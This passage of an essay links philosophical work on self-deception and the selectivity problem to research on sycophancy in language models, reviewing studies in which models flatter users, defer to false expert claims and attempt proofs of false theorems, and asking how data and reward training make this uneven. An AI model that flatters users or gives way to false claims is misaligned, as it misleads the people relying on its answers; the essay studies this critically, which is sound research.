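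The model also explains bias against what a person wants. If the evidence made Gordon's innocence 70% likely, his colleagues would still not accept it, although they want it to be true. Mele calls this "twisted" self-deception. His example is an insecure, jealous husband who believes on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, though he wants this to be false. Wrongly believing that she is faithful may be the worse error for him, because he would then do nothing to protect the marriage from a rival. The simple claim that people tend to believe what they want to be true can't explain his belief.

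His case also shows how the model could fit too many outcomes. A more trusting husband with the same wish to keep his marriage believes that his wife is faithful, and we can say that he dreaded wrongly suspecting her. Unless we have evidence beyond each man's belief of which error he dreads, the model fits whatever either of them believes.

The threshold is calculated as in Talbott's model of rational biasing. In his terms, *b* is how much better it is to believe *p* than not to when *p* is true, and *a* is how much worse it is when *p* is false. With the utilities invented earlier for the driver with the leaking brakes, *a* is 100 and *b* is 2, so she needs to be more than 98% confident before trusting the brakes. For a mother who would rather believe her son is innocent even if he is guilty, *a* is negative, so no probability of his innocence is too low for her to believe in it. Talbott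 and Mele can agree about which of the two women will be biased and disagree only about whether she acts on her preferences intentionally.

### Bermúdez's rejoinder

Bermúdez replied in 2000 that the selectivity problem returns even when we take the costs of error into account. In the passage Jurjako quotes, he says that his motives give him a low threshold for accepting many hypotheses and a high one for rejecting them, and that his evidence about these hypotheses is marginal enough to make self-deception possible. Yet he says he deceives himself about only a small proportion of them. He asks, "Why those and not others?" and answers that he intends to acquire the belief only in those cases.

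Gordon's case is also the wrong kind of example if, as Bermúdez insists, the problem isn't about differences between people. But this is easily fixed, because the error-cost model applies just as well to one person considering two claims. The mother at the trial loses little by wrongly believing in her son, because the court will decide his case whatever she thinks. If she wrongly believes that her doctor has made a mistake, she may go without an operation she needs.

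The point about the many other hypotheses is harder to answer because it holds the costs fixed. It depends, however, on there being many hypotheses that match in this way, and Bermúdez neither lists them nor measures their thresholds. The cost of an error is also easy to misjudge. A man might think it does not matter whether he is a gifted singer, and so expect to find it easy to flatter himself. But if his friends have asked him to perform at a wedding next month, a false belief in his talent could lead to a humiliating evening.

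The evidence may differ too. A person with a threshold of 0.2 would accept a claim with a probability of 0.25 but not one with a probability of 0.15, though the evidence is against both. Bermúdez requires only that the evidence leave room for self-deception, and it can leave more room in some cases than in others.

The room for bias also depends on how vague the claim is. Mele cites a survey of a million high-school seniors in which 25% placed themselves in the top 1% for ability to get along with others. According to a commentary printed with his article, 25% of men probably wouldn't place themselves in the top 1% for height. A man might want to be tall as much as he wants to be likeable, and might lose as little by being wrong about it, but only "getting along with others" can be defined in whatever way suits him.

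If someone finds two claims that are alike in desire, cost of error, evidence and vagueness, but bias about only one of them, we would have reason to look for a further factor. That factor might be an intention, but we would still have to ask why it arose only in that case.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating Mele's four conditions for self-deception as a theory of its causes. Bermúdez directs the selectivity problem at the second and third conditions, but Mele offers the four as conceptually sufficient for self-deception. The second condition requires biased treatment of the evidence, so someone who badly wants *p* to be true but weighs the evidence fairly doesn't meet it and is not a counterexample. Such cases do raise the causal question of why a desire leads to bias in some cases and not others, which Mele answers with the error-cost model.

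### The cold-water experiment

In stories like Gordon's, we stipulate that everything except the costs is the same, but an experiment can come closer to ensuring it. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose actions that are signs of a good outcome even though the actions don't cause it. Their participants were 38 undergraduates, who did one cold-water trial before physical exercise and another after it.

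According to the Stanford University News Service, the students thought they were helping to investigate how rapid changes in temperature affect heart rate after exercise. The experimenters told them that their tolerance of the water after exercise indicated which of two types of heart they had. They told one group that greater tolerance was the good sign, and the other that lower tolerance was. Keeping an arm in the water for longer, or taking it out sooner, could change what the result seemed to show but not what type of heart a student had.

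Most students nevertheless shifted their tolerance in the healthy direction. According to a popular account on the website Exploring Your Mind, 29 of the 38 students denied trying to shift it, and 60% of those 29, or about 17 students, believed they had a healthy heart. The experimenters tried to make lying pointless by having the students fill in their questionnaires anonymously. They also told the students that only a change between the two trials would reveal their heart type, and that nobody present at one trial would know the result of the other.

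Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the students believed they had not tried to change their tolerance and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele sees no need for the second belief. He compares the students to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love and thinks they would love a successful lawyer. She believes she is enrolling only because she wants to be a lawyer. Her wish for her parents' love can motivate her without her believing, at any level, that it does. Similarly, the students only had to want a healthy heart and believe that a change in tolerance would be evidence of one.

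Mele also has an explanation for why the students thought they weren't trying. Quattrone and Tversky had suggested that the students could maintain their denials because people commonly believe that pain thresholds are beyond voluntary control. Mele adds that the students' motive could make that belief more prominent in their minds and draw their attention away from signs of effort, such as the intensity of the pain. On his reading, they may have deceived themselves about what they were doing without intending to acquire a false belief about it.

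The error-cost model suggests a still simpler possibility, that the students never tried to change their tolerance. A student with an arm in cold water has to judge whether the pain has become intolerable. If holding out longer is the sign of a healthy heart, wrongly judging the pain intolerable is the worse error, so he will need stronger pain to convince him. If giving up sooner is the healthy sign, wrongly judging the pain tolerable is worse, and weaker pain will convince him. Tolerance would then shift in opposite directions in the two groups. But which error seemed worse would depend on what else the students believed. Someone who thought doctors could cure a bad heart if they caught it early might be more afraid of false reassurance.

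Intentionalists can still find some support here, since people who hold out in order to produce good news about themselves are doing something quite like rigging the evidence. But on either reading, the experiment's most useful feature for the selectivity problem is that the experimenters knew before the second trial how the groups differed, because they had told each group something different. The experiment can't explain why 29 students denied making an effort and the other nine did not, because nobody had recorded a difference between them beforehand.

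### Epistemic values and "other things being equal"

Costs may affect some people's judgement more than others'. Patrizia Pedrini, whose 2010 proposal Jurjako discusses, argues that people resist self-deception when they embody epistemic values such as truth, accuracy, completeness and impartiality. Embodying a value means being disposed to act on it, not just approving of it. A generous person, for example, is disposed to help people in need. A mother who embodied these epistemic values might want her son to be innocent as much as any other mother does, and have as low a threshold for believing it, but she would examine the prosecutor's evidence to find out whether he did it.

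One obvious worry is that, through weakness of will, someone may sincerely value impartiality and still fail to be impartial when a wish is strong enough. Pedrini answers that such a person judges impartiality to be valuable but doesn't really value it. Jurjako objects that a disposition can be present without showing itself. Sugar is soluble even if it won't dissolve in water that is already saturated, and a wish might likewise defeat the mother's impartiality on one occasion without removing the disposition. Pedrini could insist that nobody who deceives herself fully embodies the values, but nearly everyone falls short of that, so this does little to explain why self-deception occurs on one occasion and not on another.

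Values that vary with context would be a better explanation. Jurjako imagines a successful scientist who is scrupulous about evidence in her work but ignores it in her private life when something there matters to her. Saying that she embodies epistemic values only at work would explain nothing if our only evidence were that she is biased only at home. But we could look for other evidence. Suppose she also believes unchecked gossip about neighbours she hardly knows. She has no wish for the gossip to be true, so this would suggest that her standards are lower outside work, and that they help explain how she came to be wrong about her marriage.

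Jurjako himself thinks the selectivity problem sets too high a standard for psychological explanations, which hold only other things being equal. Wanting sweets usually leads people to the shop, and we don't abandon that generalisation when someone who wants sweets stays at home. He argues that a desire that *p* be true is likewise enough to bias belief, other things being equal, and that when the desire produces no bias, other things are not equal.

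He recognises that this might look like "a sort of magic bullet", so he sketches what the normal background conditions would be. They include how far a person falls short of an ideally rational one. Let ρᵢ be a score from 0 to 1 for how rationally she handles evidence in context *i*. An ideal reasoner scores 1 in every context, and over *N* contexts the person's distance from that ideal is

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − ρᵢ)².

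The larger the distance *d* is, the more likely a desire is to bias her beliefs. Jurjako suggests that a desire would presumably have little or no influence on someone with a distance of 0.09 or less.

This is a reasonable way to describe how prone a person is to self-deception overall, but it can't show where the bias occurs. Suppose we score two people on work, money, health and family. Clara scores 1 in the first three and 0 on family, so her distance is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25. Ben scores 0.5 in all four, so each of his terms is 0.25 and his distance is also 0.25. The measure can't distinguish Clara, who is biased only about her family, from Ben, who is moderately biased about everything. Their separate scores do differ, but Clara's zero only means that she handles evidence about her family badly, which is the fact we wanted to explain.

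Jurjako is right that an explanation can have exceptions, but his own sugar example shows that we can ask what causes them. When sugar fails to dissolve, a chemist can say more than that other things were not equal. She can say that the water was saturated, which she could have measured before adding the sugar.

### Anxiety, relief and control

The account so far explains bias mainly by desire, with the cost of error deciding where it occurs. Some philosophers think that emotion can also bias belief on its own. Mele leaves open the possibility that emotions sometimes bias belief when no motive does. For example, a woman who is furious with a friend may believe that he has never been any use to her, even if she doesn't want that to be true, and see that it is false once she calms down.

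The philosopher Annette Barnes gives anxiety a larger role, arguing that the function of self-deception is to reduce it. This fits the mother at the trial well but the driver less well, since trusting her brakes would relieve the driver's anxiety and she still doesn't trust them. One answer is that anxiety has different effects depending on whether a person can do anything about the danger. The driver can stop the car, but the mother can't change what her son has done, so she can only change what she believes about it.

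There is some evidence that control matters. The psychologists Erica Dawson, Kenneth Savitsky and David Dunning found that people were less inclined to seek information about a disease if they thought it untreatable, and that treatability predicted this better than severity did. Avoiding information is not itself self-deception, but it is one way people come to deceive themselves. The finding also fits the error-cost model, because wrongly believing that one is healthy means missing treatment if the disease is treatable, but may do little harm if it isn't.

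The jealous husband is awkward for Barnes's account because his belief keeps his anxiety going. She replies that a belief like his may relieve a different worry. She imagines a man who would be devastated to learn that his friend thinks more highly of his wife than of him. Believing that the two are having an affair gives him another explanation of why the friend is always so ready to help her. This could happen, but if we may suppose a hidden worry whenever the obvious one gets worse, the account will fit any belief. Her explanation would be more convincing if the man had shown signs of minding about his friend's opinion before he became suspicious.

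Anxiety and control together still don't explain some cases. Gordon's mother and father might be equally anxious, unable to help him and sure to feel better if they believed him innocent, but only his mother might believe it. One proposal is that self-deception occurs when the brain's dopamine system dominates other areas, which would be a real difference between the parents if it happened only in the mother. But to explain her bias this way, researchers would need to measure that dominance independently of the bias, preferably before she heard the evidence.

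### A difference that can be checked independently

These replies suggest that any solution to the selectivity problem, including an intentionalist one, should name a difference between the biased case and the unbiased one that we can check without relying on knowing which one was biased. The danger to Gordon's colleagues meets this standard, since we can find out who would be at risk from a traitor without knowing what they believe about him. What a doctor has told a patient about treatment also meets it. A dread of error that we infer from a husband's suspicions does not, and neither does an intention that we infer from the bias alone.

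Kunda's work on caffeine comes close to applying the standard. She set how serious the reported hazards would sound before anyone gave an opinion, and women who consumed a lot of caffeine were more sceptical of the article than other women only when the hazards were serious. This is good evidence that the threat made the difference, but weaker evidence for error costs in particular, because a more serious disease also makes readers wish more strongly that the article were wrong. An experiment could separate the two by describing an equally serious disease to everyone and telling only some of them that giving up caffeine would cure it.

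The same can be done on a smaller scale with Don, preferably by changing what he would lose if he wrongly dismissed the referees. Asking him what he would lose might not help much, since his answer could be as biased as his reading of their comments. Suppose the editor offers to publish the article if he deals with the referees' main objection within a month. Their comments are the same, and he wants them to be mistaken as much as before, but wrongly dismissing them would now lose him a publication. It would support Mele's explanation if he reread the comments and saw that they were right, and count against it if he kept insisting that they had misunderstood him.

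Meeting the standard doesn't require predicting every case, and it doesn't rule out intentions. Don's learning to avoid the referees' comments would still be some independent evidence of a goal. For a language model, researchers could check, for example, the reward gap in this way. This is the difference in reward between a reply that agrees with the user and an accurate reply to the same prompt. They can measure it before looking at the trained model's answers, by scoring pairs of replies they wrote themselves.

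## How unevenly language models distort, and whether the stakes are equal

The most direct evidence of where a model distorts in everyday use comes from Anthropic's study of people seeking guidance. Anthropic randomly sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier found 37,657 in which someone asked what to do in their own life, and sorted most of them into nine subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

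The grader found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Outside relationships, the rate was about 7%.

These rates are measured per conversation, not per reply, and a longer conversation gives a model more chances to flatter. If every reply had a 2% chance of being sycophantic whatever the subject, about 10% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one sycophantic reply, compared with about 25% of those with fourteen. A difference in length could therefore produce much of the gap. The grader may also contribute to it. Anthropic checked only a small subset of the grader's verdicts by hand, and it is hard to define a suitably frank reply about someone's faith. If the grader flagged flattery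 more readily in replies about partners than in replies about pensions, the rates would differ even if Claude had been equally frank about both.

### The same claim in eleven wordings

For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, designed their prompts to be comparable. They had GPT-5 write 40 yes/no questions on which reasonable people might disagree, ten each on hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine. One question was whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds.

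Each question came in eleven wordings. One was the question itself, and the other ten asserted the claim or its opposite as a plain statement, a belief or a conviction. The beliefs and convictions belonged to either "I" or "the user". The researchers put each prompt ten times to each of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave 13,200 replies in total. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every reply from 0 to 3 on five aspects of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a total between 0 and 15.

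Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to assertions of the same claims scored much higher. The reported gap of 24 percentage points is a difference in scores, not in the share of replies that were sycophantic. It is hard to reconcile with the reported median score of 1, since 24% of a 15-point scale would be 3.6 points, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Among assertions, scores also rose with the user's apparent certainty, from plain statements to beliefs to convictions.

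To compare these influences, the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant. Its coefficients are on a log-odds scale, so a difference of *d* multiplies the odds of scoring above any given level by e^*d*. The last column below is calculated from these coefficients.

| Comparison | Difference in coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
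| Assertion rather than question | 3.52 | 34 |
| GPT-4o rather than GPT-5 replying | 1.56 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than GPT-5 grading | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| Conviction rather than plain statement | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Relationships rather than medicine | 0.43 | 1.5 |

The subjects rank as Anthropic's figures would suggest, with more sycophancy about relationships than about health. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the experiment from April 2026, describes topic as having "only a small impact" and notes that the choice of grader had a much larger one. Even this small effect is less certain than it looks, because the statistical model has no term for the individual question. With only ten questions on each subject, a few that happened to invite agreement could move the estimate for a whole subject.

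### Why subject matters more in real conversations

Anthropic's rates imply that the odds of sycophancy were more than four times as high in conversations about relationships as in other conversations. In the matched prompts, the odds of a higher score were only about 1.5 times as high for relationships as for medicine. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

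One candidate is that people write differently about different subjects. Suppose that a model is sycophantic in 30% of conversations in which the user asserts something and in 2% of those in which the user only asks, regardless of subject. If users assert things in 82% of conversations about relationships and in 18% of the others, the rates come out at 25% and 7%, much as Anthropic found. The subject has no effect of its own in this example. However, the example needs an enormous difference in how people write, and Anthropic chose its conversations because the users were asking what to do. Most of them must have contained a question. Then again, "Should I leave him?" at the end of four paragraphs about his faults is hardly the kind of neutral question that Dubois and colleagues used. (Anthropic also found that users pushed back more often about relationships.)

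People's messages also differ in content. The matched prompts contain general claims about couples, illnesses or pastimes, and none requires the model to judge an absent person from the account of someone who is angry with him. Such judgments may be a large part of what makes relationships different, and matching the prompts removes them. Both results could then be right. Anthropic measured the difference a subject makes together with everything that usually accompanies it, while the institute's researchers measured the difference that remains when the wording is the same.

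An experiment could help determine how much of the gap comes from wording. Dubois and colleagues also had models restate a user's assertion as a question before answering it, which reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic. Researchers could do the same with real messages about relationships and health. Wording would be the main cause if the gap between the subjects nearly closed, but if the gap stayed, we would have to look at the content.

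Some newer evidence suggests that content matters. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ten language models rated replies to scenarios about conflicts in personal life and at work. Replies about personal conflicts tended to get higher sycophancy ratings. Both kinds of scenario involve a conflict, so the user's being in a dispute can't by itself explain the difference. Among the recent models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored moderate to high. But the comparison of scenario types rests on few observations, and its *p*-value of 0.023 makes it more suggestive than conclusive.

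### Subjects with right answers

Advice has no answer key, so researchers who study it rely on a grader's judgment of what frankness requires. Exam questions avoid this problem. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 academic and professional domains. Each model answered every question twice, once in a neutral version and once in a version that added a false claim from a supposed expert. In a medical question, for example, a supposed experienced physician said that a particular wrong option was correct. The "follow rate" is the share of questions on which the model gave the expert's wrong answer in the second version.

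The table gives follow rates for three of the models in some of the domains.

| Domain | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | Qwen 2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 0% | 43% | 97% |
| Anatomy | 3% | 66% | 96% |
| Professional medicine | 4% | 76% | 84% |
| Philosophy | 2% | 87% | 94% |
| Professional law | 8% | 93% | 95% |
| International law | 5% | 94% | 98% |
| Global facts | 9% | 98% | 100% |
| All 13 domains | 4% | 80% | 94% |

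Only GPT-4, the oldest of OpenAI's models in the table, shows a strongly uneven pattern. The small Qwen model almost always followed the expert and GPT-5 almost never did, so their rates could vary little between domains. Çelebi and colleagues report follow rates above 85% in several domains, which match GPT-4's rates alone. They describe these figures as averages across all their models, but that can't be right, because the overall rates of the 22 models average only 38%.

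In each domain, a different expert also vouched for the wrong answers, such as a lawyer in law and a physician in medicine. Çelebi and colleagues suggest that expert authority may count for more in these fields. If so, part of the unevenness comes from who was speaking rather than from the subject of the question.

Mathematics looks safe in this table, at least for GPT-5, but not in every kind of test. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a language model turn each into a plausible but false theorem. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined them, leaving 504. The researchers then asked ten models to prove the false theorems. GPT-5, the best of them, produced a supposed proof 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst, 70%.

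GPT-5 never followed the false expert in elementary mathematics but went along with nearly three in ten of the false theorems. The competition problems are far harder, and a request to prove something presupposes that it is true, whereas a multiple-choice question lists the right answer. The form of the task matters even when difficulty doesn't vary much. Petrov and colleagues compared proofs with single-answer problems, choosing proof problems that each model could solve about as often as the single-answer ones. Most models were more sycophantic about proofs, Qwen3-235B by 22.5 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was less sycophantic about them by 18.3 points. A single ranking of subjects, or even of tasks within a subject, is therefore unlikely to hold for every model.

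In an earlier study of mathematics and medicine, *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged the answers of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. They found sycophancy in 58% of cases, but in 44% of cases the model changed a wrong answer to the right one ("progressive" sycophancy). In only 15% did it change a right answer to a wrong one ("regressive" sycophancy). In computational tasks, the regressive rate was 3.5% when the challenge came after the model's answer and 8.1% when it came beforehand. Both rates are well below 15%, so the rate in medicine must have been higher.

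Some of these differences depend on details of the prompts. Models respond differently to challenges made before and after they answer, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the SycEval method, attributes most of that difference to whether the prompt named a particular alternative answer, not to the timing. Moving the output-format instruction also changed how often models gave in. The models still gave in at every strength of challenge, so the behaviour is real. But small differences between subjects or between models are not good evidence unless the prompts are otherwise the same.

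### Separating distortion from ignorance

A model may agree with a false claim only because it can't answer the question correctly. Researchers can check this in PARROT because each question has two versions, and the neutral one shows how the model answers without the false claim.

| Model | Followed the false claim | Already gave that answer | Changed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 | 35 | 12 |
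| GPT-4.1 | 133 | 83 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 140 | 44 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 1,045 | 125 | 920 |

GPT-5 had given the same wrong answer without the expert in three-quarters of the cases in which it seemed to follow him. Its highest follow rate, 9% on global facts, is nine questions out of a hundred. It changed its answer to the expert's on only twelve questions in all thirteen domains, which is too few to show any pattern across subjects. GPT-4 changed its answer in 920 cases and had been right in 698 of them, so its pattern isn't mainly due to not knowing the answer.

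However, ignorance comes in degrees, and when a model only slightly favors the right answer, a small influence can change its answer. Çelebi and colleagues found that models tended to conform more in areas where they were less certain. BrokenMath reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which on proof problems accepted 21.5% of the false theorems when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. But GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 42.4% and 43.2%, so lack of ability doesn't explain its errors.

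Petrov and colleagues also tried a version in which the conversation made it look as if the model had invented the false theorem itself. The models tried to prove it more often than before, by up to 15.6 percentage points. Because no user had put the theorem forward in this version, some of what the benchmark counts as sycophancy must be a failure to question whatever the conversation already contains.

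Another way to control for ignorance is to keep only the questions that a model first answers correctly, and then introduce the false claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions with 1.2 million trials, uses this method in its longer exchanges. In some of its single exchanges, the model receives the verified answer in its instructions, so it can't go wrong for lack of information. Keeping only correct first answers still lets in lucky guesses, which might change when the model is asked again, even if nobody objects. Yao and colleagues therefore compare a follow-up that expresses doubt with a baseline follow-up that only asks for the final answer.

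### When a prior belief looks like a motive

A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees isn't always distorting, because what the user says can be evidence. Suppose the correct answer to a question is C, and a model gives C a probability of 60%, B 15% and the other two options 12.5% each. A user who is right nine times out of ten, and whose mistakes fall equally on the wrong options, says that the answer is B. Bayes' rule multiplies each option's probability by the chance that the user would say B if that option were correct. This gives 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 for B, 0.6 × 0.033 = 0.02 for C, and about 0.004 for each of the others. Dividing 0.135 by the total gives B a new probability of about 83%. A model that accepted that the user was this reliable would be right to switch to B, even though B is false. If it had started with a probability of 99% for C, it should have kept C.

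Research on politically motivated reasoning in people faces much the same difficulty. Researchers typically find that people judge a study to be better when its result suits their political side. Loyalty to their side could explain this, but so could the different beliefs that people on each side start with, since it can be reasonable to trust a study less because its result is surprising.

Two people might read the same study, which reports that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Both think that 70% of such studies are sound, meaning that they report the truth, and that the rest are equally likely to report either result. Before reading the study, the first person thought the claim was 80% likely to be true, and the second thought it was 20% likely. After reading it, the probability that the study is sound is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.15), or 79%, for the first reader and 0.14/(0.14 + 0.15),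 or 48%, for the second. If one votes for the right and the other for the left, the difference looks like partisan bias, although no motive affected either judgement.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that the standard study designs often fail to support conclusions about political motives. According to the notes to *How does your identity influence what you believe?*, an interview with Tappin, ordinary prior beliefs might produce the results. Kunda's caffeine experiment partly avoids this objection. If heavy and light consumers started with different beliefs about caffeine, that was presumably as true of the men as of the women. But heavy and light consumers differed much less in how convinced they were among the men than among the women.

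Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can put the neutral question and the loaded one to the same model from the same starting state, and so measure its prior answer directly. A person who has heard a claim can't go back to not having heard it. The researcher still has to make the user's view worthless as evidence. In one prompt from Yao and colleagues, the user admits to getting such questions wrong almost every time but offers an answer anyway. Taken literally, the admission is a reason to move away from that answer, so a move towards it would be hard to justify. In other prompts, a professor hopes that a particular answer is correct, without claiming that it is. A hope is much weaker evidence than a professional opinion, but it shows just as clearly what the speaker would like to hear. They also have prompts that merely mention an option, which helps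 to check whether repeating a letter is enough to make a model more likely to choose it.

### Two meanings of equal stakes

The selectivity argument requires cases with equal stakes, and it isn't obvious what that would mean for a model. The stakes might be equal for the user, who has something to lose from a wrong answer and may badly want a particular one. Or they might be equal in training, if the reward gap between agreeing and being accurate was the same in each case.

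Two cases can have equal stakes for the user without having equal rewards in training. Suppose the user who asked about her quarrel and her painkiller wanted equally strongly both times to be told she was right. Suppose also that, in training, a reply like the one condemning her partner would have scored 0.7 and a frank one 0.5, while a reply approving the dose would have scored 0.1 and a correction 0.8. The reward would then favour agreement by 0.2 in the quarrel and correction by 0.7 in the case of the dose. These numbers are invented, but they show why equal stakes for the user don't create a selectivity problem for the training account. That account explains distortion by data and reward, so a test of it needs cases that are alike in both. In the example of the mother at the trial, it was reasonable to compare cases with equally strong desires, because the deflationary account explains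 her bias by what she wants.

Anthropic's study holds neither kind of stakes fixed. Its users had very different things to lose, and the subjects they discussed may have differed just as much in how training rewarded agreement. The institute's experiment keeps the claim the same across all eleven wordings, so what the user stands to lose stays roughly the same, although a user who states a conviction seems to care more about the answer than one who asks a question. The experiment does not match stakes across subjects, and recovery from surgery matters more than Italian food. Dubois and colleagues suggest that models were less sycophantic about health because developers have put stronger safeguards on high-stakes subjects. If they are right, the two kinds of stakes are connected, because developers adjust training to what users stand to lose. Comparing ordinary conversations on different subjects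 would then not be enough to show which kind matters.

PARROT comes closest to holding the user's stakes equal across subjects. Little depends on an exam question in either international law or elementary mathematics, but GPT-4 followed the false expert on 94% of the law questions and 43% of the mathematics questions. This is good evidence that distortion can be uneven when users have equally little to lose. The two subjects still aren't a matched pair, since the model may have been less certain of its answers in law, and the experts were different.

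*SyPS* (2026) keeps the situation the same and changes what the user wants from the reply. In one version, the user adds that they really need to hear that their view is reasonable. In another, they mention that some people think it may be wrong. This isolates the user's wish better than comparing subjects does, but it doesn't hold the reward gap fixed, because the people who judged replies in training may have favoured a comforting reply more strongly when the user had asked for comfort.

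None of these designs matches cases by reward gap. To do that, researchers would need the reward model that a developer used in training. They could write an agreeing reply and an accurate reply to each of many prompts about relationships and health, score the replies, and pair prompts from the two subjects that have the same gap between scores. They would also have to check that the accurate answer had a similar lead in both prompts before the user expressed a view, and that the training data were comparable. If the model still flattered users about one subject and corrected them about the other, that would be a much closer counterpart to Bermúdez's matched cases than any difference in rates between relationships and medicine. Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial models, since companies seldom release their reward models, but they could try it on open models whose developers have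 published both the training data and the reward model.

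## How data and reward can produce uneven distortion without intent

How often a model flatters its users depends on the reward gap, on how likely the flattering reply was before reward training, and on how hard that training pushed the model towards high scores. On the training account, pretraining text first makes certain replies likely on each subject. Raters then prefer some replies to others, and a reward model extends their preferences to prompts they never saw. Finally, optimisation can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Each step can differ between subjects, and none requires an intention to distort.

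### What the text makes likely

A base model continues text much as people would have written it, and people are often wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. We want a model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

If training stopped after pretraining, a model could repeat false beliefs from its text, and how often it did so would depend on the subject. Suppose a false belief about fevers appears in 2% of the passages that discuss the question, because doctors wrote most of them, while a false belief about dieting appears in 50%. A model that matched the frequencies in its text would make the first error 2% of the time and the second half of the time.

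Text also contains patterns in how people respond to each other. An online complaint about an ex-boyfriend probably gets a lot of sympathy, while a faulty proof probably gets corrections. A base model could learn to continue the two kinds of message differently. This is a guess about what people write, but it would fit Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already shift their answers towards a claim in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning demonstrations could have a similar effect if they include warm replies to personal questions and blunt ones to technical questions.

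### Which replies raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided early evidence that raters favour agreement. It analysed part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies, and estimated how well each of 23 features predicted those choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose a reply, other things being equal. Raters' preference for agreement could therefore outweigh their preference for truth on some prompts but not on others.

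Agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, classified users' claims by validity before examining which replies raters preferred. They studied the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. An automatic grader scored each reply from 0, for strongly challenging the user, to 6, for explicitly validating them.

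The researchers then calculated how often the preferred reply was the more validating one, minus how often it was the less validating one. This margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two replies were most often equally validating. The margins for particular kinds of claim varied much more.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
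|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two rows for contested claims are the most useful for explaining uneven distortion, because they differ in subject but not in validity. In every dataset, raters favoured validation more strongly when the claim was moral or interpersonal, which fits the higher rates of sycophancy about relationships. But the support is limited, because taking the user's side on a question that divides experts needn't be a distortion. Where agreement is clearly a mistake, as in the last row, raters favoured validation in some datasets and disfavoured it in others.

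The explanation may partly be who judges the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters on Chatbot Arena may pick the reply they personally like, while the annotators for Community Alignment may give more thought to values. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* makes a related conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. Chatbot Arena's large margin for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but its overall margin does not, since it is smaller than that of HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers had not written the requests and only chose as if they had.

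The stakes for the user also had opposite effects in the two datasets. In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points when little depended on the claim to 2.9 when a lot did, as we might expect if the raters had the error-cost thresholds that Mele describes. In Chatbot Arena, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, but if reward scores followed the votes, developers who used different datasets could end up with rewards that treat high-stakes subjects in opposite ways.

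### How a reward model extends the preferences

To turn choices into scores, developers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If *g* is the reward gap, the score of the agreeing reply minus that of the accurate one, then

probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply = 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)).

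A gap of 0 corresponds to an even split among raters, a gap of 0.2 to 55% preferring agreement, and a gap of 1 to 73%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

Raters see only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model will receive, so its behaviour on the rest depends heavily on what the reward model learns from their choices. Suppose raters compare replies that agree with a user's claim and replies that correct it, for claims about health and about relationships. On both subjects, 80% of the claims are right. When a claim is right, 70% of raters prefer the reply that agrees. When it is wrong, only 30% do, so the raters have not favoured flattery on either subject.

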